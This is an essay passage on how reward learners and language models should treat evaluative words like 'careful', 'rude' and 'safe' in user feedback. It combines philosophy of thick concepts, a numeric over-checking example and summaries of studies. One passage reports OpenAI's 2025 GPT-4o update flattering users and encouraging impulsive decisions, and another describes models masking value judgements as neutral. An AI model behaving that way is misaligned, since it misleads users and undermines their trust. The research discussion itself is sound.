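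(0.17/0.84 + 7.57/5.6) / 2 ≈ 0.78

"Awful" scores 4.66 and "sunny" scores 0.20. After two extreme words were set aside, a simple statistical model using only this score correctly classified 39 of the other 43 words as evaluative or non-evaluative. It misclassified "cruel", "friendly", "loud" and "rich". Counting "very" instead showed a different pattern, since people say "very narrow" as readily as "very rude".

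The correct answers came partly from the researchers' own intuitions about which words evaluate, so the method doesn't fully replace those intuitions. It also can't show whether the evaluation is part of a word's meaning or its use, because people would stress the evaluation in "rude" whether the word means it or only conveys it by habit. Still, the method did much better than a related attempt using sentiment scores. Baumgartner took pairs of adjectives joined by "and" in Reddit comments and used one adjective's sentiment score to predict whether the other was evaluative. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common class.

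### The frugal host and the tame carnival

"Frugal" is usually praise, but Blackburn noted that it becomes a criticism when said of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. Matti Eklund gives an example in which "lewd", normally a criticism, describes something the speaker missed. Someone who enjoyed a carnival complains, "It just wasn't lewd. I hope it'll be lewd next year."

Older versions of the carnival example used "not lewd enough", and Hare used "too tidy". Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, shows that such phrases don't establish that a word's evaluation has reversed. "Too" and "not enough" compare something with a standard, and the criticism can come entirely from the mismatch. "The party isn't loud enough" is a complaint, though "loud" needn't be praise. Similarly, a user who calls a reply "too polite" need not be using "polite" as a criticism.

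Eklund's version avoids this problem. Some philosophers argue from cases like it that the evaluation can't be part of the word's meaning, because it changes with the context. Väyrynen agrees with the conclusion but thinks the argument fails. When fans of a reality show admire a "deceitful" contestant, the word may condemn deceit as usual while the fans imply that deceit helps people win. Jonathan Dancy suggested that the meaning could instead be evaluative, with context determining whether the evaluation is positive or negative.

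Cepollaro (2018), in *Negative or Positive?*, finds problems with three further explanations. One is that context alone supplies the evaluation. In her counterexample, two people agree on the facts, but one calls an act courageous and the other replies that it was reckless. The context is the same, yet listeners know at once who approves, even if the two words describe the act identically. This refutes the context explanation but not Väyrynen's view, because listeners also know how people normally use each word.

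The second explanation is that "lewd" is ambiguous between an approving word and a disapproving one. But the two uses are plainly related, unlike the two meanings of "bank". They also describe the same thing, unlike the two senses of "bottle" (the container and its contents). The third explanation is that the carnival-goer echoes other people's disapproval to mock it. That may be right about the carnival, but someone complaining about a frugal host doesn't seem to be echoing anybody.

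### Reading the sign

Suppose an assistant orders food for events. Its manager calls the sandwiches for a weekly meeting "frugal" as a compliment, then calls the buffet at a client's wedding "frugal" as a complaint. A fixed score of +10 for "frugal" would teach the assistant to economise on weddings, a score of −10 would teach it to overspend on meetings, and a score of 0 would discard both remarks. The score therefore needs to depend on the speaker and the occasion as well as the word.

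This holds even if a version of the semantic view is correct and "frugal" always means something good. The manager would then be using a word of praise to convey a complaint, and a reward learner has to estimate what she wants. The word's meaning could give the learner a sensible first guess, but it would still have to check whether she meant the word as praise.

The views differ on what a learner should conclude from remarks that contain no verdict. If evaluations project, "It wasn't rude" and "Was it rude?" are evidence that the manager counts rudeness against an email, although neither criticises this one. A learner could then adjust its estimate of how much she minds rudeness without lowering its rating of the reply. On the semantic view, the learner would have to infer this from the situation, for instance from the fact that she asked at all.

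If the evaluation comes from use, a designer can in principle remove it and keep the word's meaning, but that meaning may still be partly evaluative. The dispute is only about the overall verdict that a rude reply or a careless deletion is bad. Väyrynen allows that a word's meaning may contain other evaluations, such as the judgement about possible harm that Elstein and Hurka's second pattern would include in the meaning of "careless". A programmer who used the word without intending any criticism would still be relying on that judgement.

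## What is lost when "careful" is learned as a neutral feature shift?

Calling a deletion careful means judging that the assistant took enough precautions given what the user stood to lose. A system that learns "be more careful" as "run more checks" leaves out that judgement. An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong and how much of the problem a better reward function would fix.

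### From one check to eight

Suppose the coding assistant is about to delete files in production, meaning files that a live service may depend on. If it deletes them without checking, the user's expected loss is 10 points. Each check halves the remaining expected loss and costs 1 point in waiting time. The value of running n checks is therefore

V(n) = 10(1 − 0.5ⁿ) − n

Scratch files, which hold only temporary work, put just 2 points at risk, so for them the value is 2(1 − 0.5ⁿ) − n.

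| Checks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in production | 0 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 5.38 | 1.96 |
| Value for scratch files | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.25 | −2.13 | −6.01 |

In production, three checks are best. For scratch files, no number of checks does better than none.

The assistant runs one check in production, and the user says "be more careful". The user is right, since two more checks would add 1.75 to the value the user gets. The learner stores the remark as a neutral feature shift, "more checks", and gives that feature a positive weight. Because its reward is linear, it now prefers as many checks as it has time for. If it has time for eight, the user gets a value of 1.96, less than half of what they were getting when they complained. Even if the learner happened to stop at three, doing the same with scratch files would reduce that value by 1.25.

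### What "more checks" leaves out

An assistant that goes from one check to three becomes more careful, but if it then goes from three to eight it becomes fussy, and calling that "more careful" would be odd. "More checks" describes both changes equally well because it includes no standard for how many checks are enough.

How much checking counts as careful depends on what is at stake. Running the same three checks is careful in production but a waste of time in a scratch folder.

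The user also had a reason for wanting more checks, which was to avoid losing something important. A learner that values checks for their own sake could run the same search eight times, even though the repeats would find nothing new. It would also keep checking after the company introduced hourly backups that made most mistakes harmless.

Finally, "careful", unlike "more checks before deleting", gives some guidance about other tasks, such as addressing an email to a client. In some tasks, more checks would be the wrong thing to do. Every read of a failing disk may damage it further, so a careful person copies the important files off it first and examines them later.

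### Is the reward function to blame?

An engineer could object that the learner made these mistakes because it had a linear reward and only one feature, not because it separated description from evaluation. On this view, a better model could keep the separation and avoid the mistakes.

The objection holds for the standard of enough. If the designer uses 1 − 0.5ⁿ as one feature and n as another, with weights of 10 and −1, the reward peaks at three checks and is still linear in its features. A neural network like Yang and colleagues' could also learn the curve from remarks such as "be more careful" after one check and "stop fussing" after eight. The learner may need more feedback if it ignores the hint in "careful" that some amount of checking is enough, but it can still learn the standard.

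Systems also overshoot when the request contains no evaluation. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked language models to rewrite texts to be, for example, "slightly more formal" or "much longer". They used fixed formulas to score each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. From these scores they measured how far each rewrite missed the requested amount of change, and how much of its change was unrequested. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, typically missed the requested amount by nearly half. Its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median score of 0.718 for unrequested change, where 0 means none of the change was unrequested and 1 means all of it was. These models are old now, but the result suggests that learning an amount is hard even for plain descriptions.

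The dependence on stakes is harder to repair. The obvious fix is to add a variable s for how much the user stands to lose:

V(n, s) = s(1 − 0.5ⁿ) − n

The nth check adds s × 0.5ⁿ − 1 to the reward, so it is worth running only if n is less than log₂ s. For s = 10, three checks are worth running. For s = 2, the first check adds nothing to the reward and later ones reduce it. The same reward function now gives the right answer for both folders and still separates features from weights.

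But somebody has to supply s, the measure of how bad losing the file would be. The assistant can look up a file's size, its age and whether another copy exists, but these facts don't settle how much the file matters. A small folder that nobody has opened for ten years might contain old error messages or the only photographs of someone's wedding. If the designer enters a value for s, they put an evaluation in the column that was supposed to contain only facts. If the learner calculates s from size, age and copies, it has to convert them into points using weights that reflect what the user cares about.

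Suppose two users have identical folders, and the assistant has run one check in each. For the first user, who puts the possible loss at 10, a second check would add 1.5 points and be more careful. For the other, who puts it at 2, the same check would lose half a point and be fussy. The assistant could not compute a direction from the folders alone that would be right for both users. The formula resembles Elstein and Hurka's pattern for virtues and vices, in which the parts are distinct but one of them contains a further evaluation. Adding s therefore keeps the descriptive and evaluative parts separate, but the descriptive part is no longer neutral.

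The engineer can also put the user's reason into the model by rewarding outcomes instead of checks. The assistant would lose points for each important file destroyed and each minute spent, and would get none for checking itself. Repeating a useless search would then only waste time, and the assistant would check less once there were hourly backups. This is a good fix, and probably how a designer should set up the problem from the start.

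However, "be more careful" no longer translates into a simple shift in a feature, because the right update depends on what the user means. The user might mean that the assistant underestimates how bad a loss would be or how likely it is, or that its one check was sloppy. If the assistant is wrongly certain that every file has a copy, it expects to lose nothing, so putting more weight on lost files won't make it check.

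Roboticists have a similar problem when people correct a robot by pushing it, since one push changes many features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes some earlier remedies, such as updating only the feature that changed most, or estimating how well the known features explain the correction. In its own method, people move an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so that only the object can explain the correction. These methods help identify which feature a person cares about, but the learner may still not know why it matters.

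Engineers can handle new cases by adding features, for example with Feature Expansive Reward Learning, which *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* describes. To teach a robot about being above a laptop, a person guides it through a few movements that start over the laptop and end well away from it. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls steadily along each movement. This works well for a physical property that someone can demonstrate. To teach carefulness this way, the user would need one set of demonstrations for deletions, another for emails and another for failing disks. The learner would end up with three features and no indication that the mistakes had anything in common, even though the user had indicated this by using the same word each time.

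A language model could supply the connection, but, as with rudeness, its idea of carefulness would come from people's judgements and wouldn't be neutral.

The losses that remain after the engineer's reply are the dependence on stakes, the guidance for new cases, and whatever part of the user's reason the learner can't work out from the situation. They come from requiring the descriptive part to be a neutral list of features. Separation itself doesn't seem to cause any of the losses. "Bad because it was done with fewer precautions than the possible harm calls for" has distinct parts, yet it includes the stakes, the reason and a standard for how much precaution is enough, and it applies to emails as well as deletions. Someone who thinks thick terms are inseparable would say that even this longer analysis misses some careful acts. The example can't settle that dispute, because its formula assumes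 that being careful is a matter of expected losses and waiting time.

### Models that apply feedback too widely

The learner in the example is crude, and a language model would probably know not to treat scratch files like a production database. But how reliably language models make such distinctions has to be tested. The experiments below give models feedback or preferences that suit only some situations, though none uses the word "careful".

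Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, collected 100 pieces of feedback of this kind, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They wrote half themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest. They applied the feedback to a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it on requests where the feedback was relevant and requests where it wasn't, some of which were near misses. If the feedback was to answer Python coding questions with code alone, a near miss might be a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.

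| How the model received the feedback | Improvement where the feedback was relevant | Change where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, with an instruction to use it only where relevant | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, but reasoning first about whether it is relevant | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| C3PO, the researchers' training method | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Both scores compare the model with its own earlier behaviour. A perfect system would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. With the feedback in its prompt, the model changed its answers to irrelevant requests almost as much as its answers to relevant ones. Reasoning before answering made it more cautious on both kinds of request, so it also followed the feedback less on the relevant ones.

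C3PO did better because GPT-4 wrote examples of requests where each piece of feedback applied, along with near misses where it didn't. Training then changed the model's answers to the relevant requests and kept its answers to the others the same. The method therefore relies on GPT-4's judgement of where the feedback applies. That judgement is fairly easy when the user mentions emails to their boss, but harder when the feedback is "be more careful", which doesn't specify the requests it covers.

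Larger and more recent models have the same problem. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, gave ten models the stored preferences of invented users, such as a liking for jokes or emojis, and asked them to write formal messages to people like tax officials and loan officers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 applied unsuitable preferences 40.95% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 86.48% of the time. One loan application began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten models could list the users' preferences perfectly when asked, so the errors came from misjudging when a preference applied.

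An explicit instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences helped a lot. Gemini's rate fell to 12.80% and GPT-5.2's to 21.52%, while both models still applied most of the suitable ones. The models could evidently often tell which preferences were unsuitable, but didn't act on this by default. Newer models may well do better. To score the models, Yoon and colleagues had to decide which preferences suited which messages. They found language models too inconsistent at this, so three of the researchers labelled every case by hand and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. Deciding whether a preference suited a message was itself an evaluation, much like deciding on s.

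Other studies find that stored information about a user affects unrelated work. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without memories of earlier conversations on 1,700 questions designed to reveal excessive personalisation. Adding memory lowered the models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. According to *Beyond Similarity* (2026), memories can also bias the settings an agent chooses when it uses software tools, which is closer to the danger for a coding assistant. Because these memories include much more than feedback, the studies are only indirect evidence about corrections.

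The reverse failure, in which a model has a user's corrections as written rules but doesn't follow them, is also common. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 19 tasks from one person's real sessions with coding agents. In each task, the person had previously corrected the agent about something relevant, such as cleaning up temporary files. Six models followed the user's preferences in 31.6% of checks without the corrections, and in 55.0% when given all of them as written rules. Giving them only the relevant rules made no real difference (54.0%). The models followed the preferences in 70.1% of checks when the rules specified when they applied and what counted as following them, and a separate checker used these criteria while the agent worked.

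The coding assistant could therefore check scratch files three times and then fail to check in production. Zhou and colleagues address both problems by storing each correction with its scope, conditions and exceptions. If the meaning or scope of a remark stays unclear, their system doesn't turn it into an active rule. "Be more careful" might well be too unclear to become one, unless the surrounding conversation showed what the user was worried about.

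### The case for the neutral reading

Despite these losses, there are good reasons to learn neutral directions. One is that people who want opposite things can share them, as the users of Yang and colleagues' system share its phrase vectors. An engineer who looks after production files would get a positive weight on "more checks", and a colleague who works mostly with scratch files would get a negative one, without anyone relabeling the training data. If the shared part of the system had learned that more checks are good, it would have to unlearn this for the colleague.

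Another advantage is that people can inspect what the system has learned, at least when the features have names. In the regression that Sumers and colleagues use, every weight belongs to a feature such as "yellow". A user who looked at the weights after saying "be more careful" would see a large positive number next to "checks" and nothing about the kind of folder, and could correct it before the assistant wasted an afternoon. (Yang and colleagues' unnamed features don't allow this.)

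Named features also let a machine ask sensible questions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns from demonstrations and measures how much each feature varies between them. If the distance to a laptop is nearly the same every time, the person was probably controlling it on purpose. If the distance varies widely, the robot can't tell whether the person cares about it, so it names that feature and asks for demonstrations that address it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of check to choose what to ask people to compare. The method still assumes a linear reward, though a language model may supply the list of features. A coding assistant built this way might ask "Do you want this many checks for scratch files too?", and the answer would undo much of the damage in the example. It could ask this only if the type of folder was on its list of features.

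The neutral reading also avoids assuming that a user shares the value judgment a word usually carries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a laissez-faire capitalist may see nothing bad about selfishness. Suppose such a person has an AI agent negotiate a contract and calls its opening offer "selfish". A learner that treats the word as a criticism will make the next offer more generous, which may be the opposite of what he wants. If the learner reads the word neutrally, it will instead record that the offer favoured his side and look for other evidence of whether he minded.

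Separating description from evaluation is easy to take too far, because most people who call something selfish or careless are complaining. A learner can use a word's usual valence as its first guess about the speaker's evaluation and still keep the description and the evaluation in separate variables.

### Keeping only the thumbs-down

A system can also make the opposite mistake and keep only the verdict. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods on a "compression spectrum", from training on the full text of a critique to reducing the critique to a single number. If the coding assistant's app turned "be more careful" into a thumbs-down, the model would learn no more than it would from "That was bad".

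A score can hide the difference between two complaints. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* gives the example of two critiques, one calling a response "redundant but correct" and the other calling a response "compact" but full of typos. Both might become a reward of 0.8, and from that number alone the writers couldn't tell that the first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

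OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure to which verdicts of this kind may have contributed. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o and, among other changes, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish a kind answer from a flattering one. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

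*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well models improved faulty answers with and without seeing what the user had said about them. On naturalistic conversations, a large model fixed the user's problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. A small model fixed it in 53% and 26%. Without the feedback, the models were in roughly the same position as if they had received only a thumbs-down, because they had to improve an answer without being told what was wrong with it. The large model often guessed the problem correctly, but it needed the user's words in about one case in five.

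## Can descriptions replace verdicts when people label something "safe"?

"Safe" looks easier to turn into a measurement than "careful" or "rude", because engineers have been measuring risk for decades. They usually estimate how likely each possible harm is and how severe it would be, multiply the two, and add up the results to get the expected harm. If "safe" just means that the expected harm is low, people don't need to give verdicts on safety. They could label facts, such as whether a user can undo an action, and a formula could estimate the expected harm from those labels.

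### "Safer" and "safe"

Risk analysts often treat safety as "the antonym of risk" (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018, *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*), so that high safety means low risk. But the glossary defines "safe" as "without unacceptable risk", and somebody has to decide what is acceptable. It also ties risk to consequences for "something that humans value", which requires a judgement about what matters before anyone measures anything. Its entry on resilience notes that calling a system resilient "is a value judgment", and the same is true of calling a system safe.

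Someone who thinks safety is measurable could give up "safe" and keep "safer", which would work like "faster", indicating a direction without setting a threshold. Ordinary usage offers some support for this. barfblog's *The trouble with meanings of risk, safety and security* (2015) reproduces a summary of research by Boholm, Möller and Hansson, who found that people often use "safe" in the comparative. They took this as evidence against treating safety as all or nothing. They also found that people rarely mean a number when they talk about risk.

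Niklas Möller, a philosopher and one of the researchers in that study, thinks that even the comparison involves evaluation. In *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), he argues that risk can't be reduced to probability and harm, because it also depends on how certain the estimates are, who bears the harm and which harms count.

Suppose the coding assistant has to move a clinic's 10,000 patient records to a new database. One method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all of them. The other always loses about ten. The expected loss is ten records either way, so by that measure the two methods are equally safe. The clinic may disagree, since it could cope with losing ten records but not 10,000. Its staff might also care that the "1 in 1,000" is a guess based on a few trial runs. They might object if the ten lost records always belonged to patients with accented letters in their names. They would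 also have to decide whether a record counts as lost if someone can retype it from paper.

An engineer could add terms for uncertainty and uneven harm to the formula, but would then have to decide how much worse an uneven loss is than an even one. That decision puts an evaluation inside the description, as the stakes do in the formula for careful deletions, but it doesn't settle whether the two can be separated. Möller thinks they must be understood as a whole.

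Judging safety requires an evaluation, but that doesn't make safety a matter of opinion. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, on a later EU-funded project by Möller, concludes that the evaluative aspects of risk do not threaten its objective ones. Once the clinic has decided what counts as a loss and how to weigh different losses, it can still be wrong about which method is safer.

### Asking for facts or for a verdict

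Even when people agree on which facts matter, they may report them differently when asked for a verdict. To test this, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four policies that should have been easy to apply: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. An item broke a policy if it had any of three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

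For each rule, the researchers took 2,000 photos or comments and had 20 people label every item in each of two conditions. In one condition, people saw only the list of features and marked which were present, and the researchers then applied the rule themselves. In the other condition, people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their decision.

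The two conditions gave different results, which suggests that a verdict is more than the facts plus the rule. In all four settings, a larger share of people gave answers that amounted to "violation" when they labelled facts than when they gave verdicts. The difference was about 10 percentage points on average for clothes and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. The two conditions differed significantly for 38% of meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about most.

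The gap remained even when the people who labelled facts were told about the setting, for instance that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome". It also did not depend on whether people gave their verdict before or after marking the features.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct verdicts. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and reported too many violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels.

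One possible reason is that people want to be surer before they accuse someone than before they describe something. Suppose a labeller thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation. To minimize expected harm, the labeller should report a violation only if its probability is above 2/(2 + 1), or about 67%. For a description, where the two mistakes might be equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%. A labeller who is 60% sure that a dog looks aggressive would then mark it as aggressive but deny that it breaks a rule against aggressive dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind but did not test it, according to Zewe's MIT News article *Study*.

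They conclude that normative judgement "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application". This goes further than their results. If the explanation above is right, facts and verdicts are still distinct, but a yes-or-no label leaves out how sure the labeller was. Some of the supposed facts were also evaluative. "Obscene", one of the features for comments, is a thick term, and "aggressive" arguably is too. The experiment does count against a cheap and tempting procedure in which a company collects yes-or-no facts from people who don't know the rule and computes the verdicts afterwards. That procedure would probably do worse with "safe", because no three-item rule defines it.

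The experiment predates the widespread use of large language models as judges, and its models were small by current standards. Zewe reports that the researchers hoped to use a small number of direct verdicts to correct a model trained on facts, and to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers. Online platforms now routinely ask language models to apply terms like "hate speech", according to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026). A model with the rule in its prompt is in a similar position to the people who gave verdicts, but it may not give close calls the same benefit of the doubt.

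### When labellers disagree

Asking for verdicts raises the problem of whose verdicts to use. Suppose ten people judge an assistant's advice on fasting, and six call it safe. Perhaps all ten were unsure what the advice was recommending, and would have agreed if the text had been clearer. Or perhaps the six had healthy adults in mind, while the other four were thinking of people with eating disorders. A learner that records only "60% safe" can't distinguish these cases, although the designer needs to respond to them differently. In the second case, somebody has to decide which readers the advice must be safe for.

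Balagopalan and colleagues point out that many large datasets hide this problem because they keep only a handful of labels per item. They also discuss Röttger and colleagues' distinction between inviting labellers to express their own beliefs and holding them all to one detailed guideline. A guideline should reduce disagreement, partly because its writer has already made the contested choices. If labellers use their own standards, the designer can see the disagreement but still has to decide how the system should handle it.

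Sometimes the disagreement is harmless, because people are talking about what they want for themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a language model classified only 47.9% of users' complaints about real answers as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86% of them. A user who wants a pasta recipe to be vegan isn't saying that all pasta recipes should be. "That isn't safe" could also be personal, if the user has a nut allergy, or it could be a warning for everyone.

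### What people say they value and what they reward

A designer could skip the labels and ask each user how much safety matters to them. In reward learning, this would mean setting part of the weight vector w from questionnaire answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how well such answers match what people reward.

Chen and colleagues used PRISM, a public dataset from 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about various qualities in an AI's responses, including whether the responses "are safe and do not risk harm". They then held several conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. This gave the researchers 29,347 scored responses from 21 models.

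For seven of the qualities, the researchers chose a feature that a computer could count in the text. For safety, this was the number of phrases expressing caution or adding a caveat. They then let each person's weight on a feature depend on that person's stated priorities:

weight = β + γS

Here β is the average weight on the feature, S is how much the person cares about the corresponding quality compared with the others, and γ is how much the weight rises with S. If stated priorities were a good guide to the weights, γ would be clearly positive. Its average over the seven qualities was 0.09 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

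The answers to the questionnaire were not meaningless, though. Chen and colleagues also measured each quality in two ways that drew on people's perceptions, and stated priorities did better there:

| How the researchers measured the quality | Average γ when they tested all three together |
|---|---|
| One feature of the text, chosen in advance | 0.00 |
| A mix of twelve text features, weighted to predict how people perceived the quality | 0.33 |
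| Other people's average rating of the model on that quality | 0.85 |

People who cared more about a quality tended to prefer models that other people rated highly on it. The relationship disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with ratings of a different quality, so it was not just a general liking for good models. The questionnaire therefore predicted people's preferences better when a model's qualities were measured by other people's ratings than by counts of words and phrases.

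Caution phrases had almost no effect on scores (0.05 points) and were essentially unrelated to whether people perceived a response as safe. A reward learner that translated "I want safe answers" into "add more caveats" would therefore have chosen a feature that these users neither rewarded nor associated with safety. But counting caveats is a crude way to measure safety because it ignores whether a caveat was needed. A better description might have worked, so the study can't show that "safe" is shapeless.

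Requests about length were a better guide. Length affected scores more than any other feature, and a typical increase in length added 5.56 points to a response's score. The researchers used simple text rules to find comments asking for shorter or longer answers. Length added less to the scores of people who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations, by 0.78 points for a typical difference in how often people asked. The pattern held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so people were not just explaining scores they had already given. Oddly, requests made in the same conversation were not clearly related to its scores.

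The text rules caught only about a fifth of the requests about length, so better detection might have revealed a stronger relationship. A similar test for comments about formatting was inconclusive. The comparison with "safe" is also somewhat biased against abstract words, because a word count measures length almost perfectly, while a count of caveats measures safety badly. Still, a designer who wants a weight on a measurable feature should probably ask about that feature. A reply to "Would you like shorter answers?" translates fairly directly into w, but someone has to decide what counts as safe before a reply to "How important is safety to you?" can be used the same way.

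Even the concrete requests barely helped predict which of two responses a person would prefer. A model that ignored individual differences got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding a person's requests and other concrete comments improved this by 0.13 percentage points, while adding stated priorities had no detectable benefit. A better model of what people in general prefer added 1.11 points. With a median of six conversations per person, there was too little data to estimate individual weights well.

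### A verdict that looks like a description

Asked whether something is safe, a language model will usually choose some reading of the word and answer, which the designer in these examples finds hard to do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a word has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people would normally argue about it. "Safe" is ambiguous because the harm could be physical, emotional or financial. It is also vague because, even for one kind of harm, there is no exact point at which the risk becomes small enough.

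People often settle the meaning of contested words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models are a special case. One model may answer the same question for millions of people, who may treat its confident reply as final. When a court or a medical body settles a definition, its reasons are usually on record and someone who disagrees can appeal or cite a rival authority, but a model's interpretation often has no such record. In 2023, after a new law prohibited school library books containing "sex acts", an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its books instead of having people review each one.

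One risk they describe is "normative smuggling", in which a model replaces the user's standards with its own and presents the result as neutral, "masking the underlying value judgment". Medical labels can also pass for plain descriptions when they contain a judgement. A doctor can calculate a patient's body mass index, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, without judging it. But calling everyone above 30 "obese" normally implies that their weight is bad for their health, and somebody had to choose the cut-off. "Qualified" can hide a choice in the same way. If an employer asks for the most qualified applicants and a model ranks them by years of experience, the employer sees the scores but not the decision to value experience over promise.

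*Making Intelligence* (2022) makes a similar argument about intelligence tests and AI benchmarks. It treats "intelligence" and "health" as thick concepts, and argues that researchers' values enter through how they define their measures. The coding assistant's designer could bring values into "safe" in the same way, by defining it as "the assistant can undo the action within an hour". If the assistant published a client's password on a web page and took the page down a minute later, its log would record the action as safe, though someone might have copied the password by then.

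Researchers had a version of this argument over Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts on everyday situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) described the project's aims as primarily descriptive, since the model learned what people judge to be right or wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that giving ethical verdicts regardless of context is itself normative, whatever the intention. The first paper had a point about how Delphi learned, but the second was right about its output, because "This is unsafe" endorses an opinion that "Most people would call this unsafe" only reports. Delphi's creators also allowed for adjustments to counteract social bias, which requires someone to decide which of people's judgements need correcting.

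Somebody has to choose what "safe" means, because an assistant can't discuss the definition before every deletion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful. Choosing an interpretation is not deceptive if the designer says what it is. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) similarly calls for evaluators to keep their assumptions visible, and Balagopalan and colleagues want dataset builders to publish the exact questions they asked their labellers.

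Publishing an interpretation of "safe" lets people dispute it, as an example from aviation shows. Slides from Transportstyrelsen, Sweden's transport agency, quote a definition from the UN's aviation body under which safety means that risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". This definition leaves open what level is acceptable, but the slides also include a grid that scores probability and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. An unlikely severe outcome scores 3, the same as a likely minor one. Someone who thinks that a small chance of a crash is much worse than frequent minor damage can object to those scores being equal.

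Publishing a definition can also lead people to satisfy it and stop thinking about what it was for. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that removing some road markings can reduce speeds and accidents, because drivers who are less sure of the rules pay more attention to one another. An assistant that only had to meet the one-hour test could likewise stop looking for harms that the test misses.

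If an assistant relies on a language model's own sense of "safe", its designer may have no written definition to publish. The designer could still test the model on hard cases, such as the clinic's two methods or the published password, and publish its answers next to those of the people who will use the assistant. A user would learn more from seeing that the model labeled the password incident safe than from a general assurance that the assistant's actions are safe.

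## Do language models represent evaluation and description separately?

Publishing a model's answers about safety shows users how it applies the word, but not how it arrives at those answers. That process matters because language models now do much of the separating of description from evaluation. QuickLAP learns from a driver's nudges and remarks, and FLEX adds new features to a robot's reward. Both use a language model to decide which features a remark concerns. Even if "careless" has distinct descriptive and evaluative parts, a model reading a programmer's complaint could mix them up. For example, it could underestimate how many checks the assistant ran because the programmer sounded displeased.

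### Directions, steering and ablation

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Each list is often several thousand numbers long and marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. An activation direction is a direction in that space along which some property of the text seems to increase. Researchers look for these directions in a model that nobody trained to have them, unlike the robot's phrase vectors, which Yang and colleagues trained to be directions.

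The simplest method is to subtract the average activation for sentences without the property from the average for sentences with it. If d is the difference, scaled to length 1, and x is the activation for a new sentence, then d · x measures how far x lies along the direction d.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of d to its activations while it is working. To ablate a direction, they subtract the part of x that lies along it:

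x′ = x − α(d · x)d

Setting α = 1 (ablation) removes the component of x along d, and setting α = 2 reverses its sign. For example, if d = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), steering by 2 gives (5, 4), ablation gives (0, 4) and α = 2 gives (−3, 4). If the model's answers change, the direction can influence them.

Two directions are independent if they are at right angles. If the directions for "good work" and "many checks" were 60 degrees apart, one step towards "good work" would also be half a step towards "many checks". The angle could also vary with the subject. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a direction universal if it points the same way in every context, and notes that other directions would need a different control for each context. The direction for "careful" could easily be one that changes with context.

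### Morality, grammar and the price of a watch

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models confuse different kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. This gave 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. A second set of 68 used the same actions but added an irrelevant object at four price levels. In one example, the speaker notices the nurse's watch while donating a kidney, and the watch is anything from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe.

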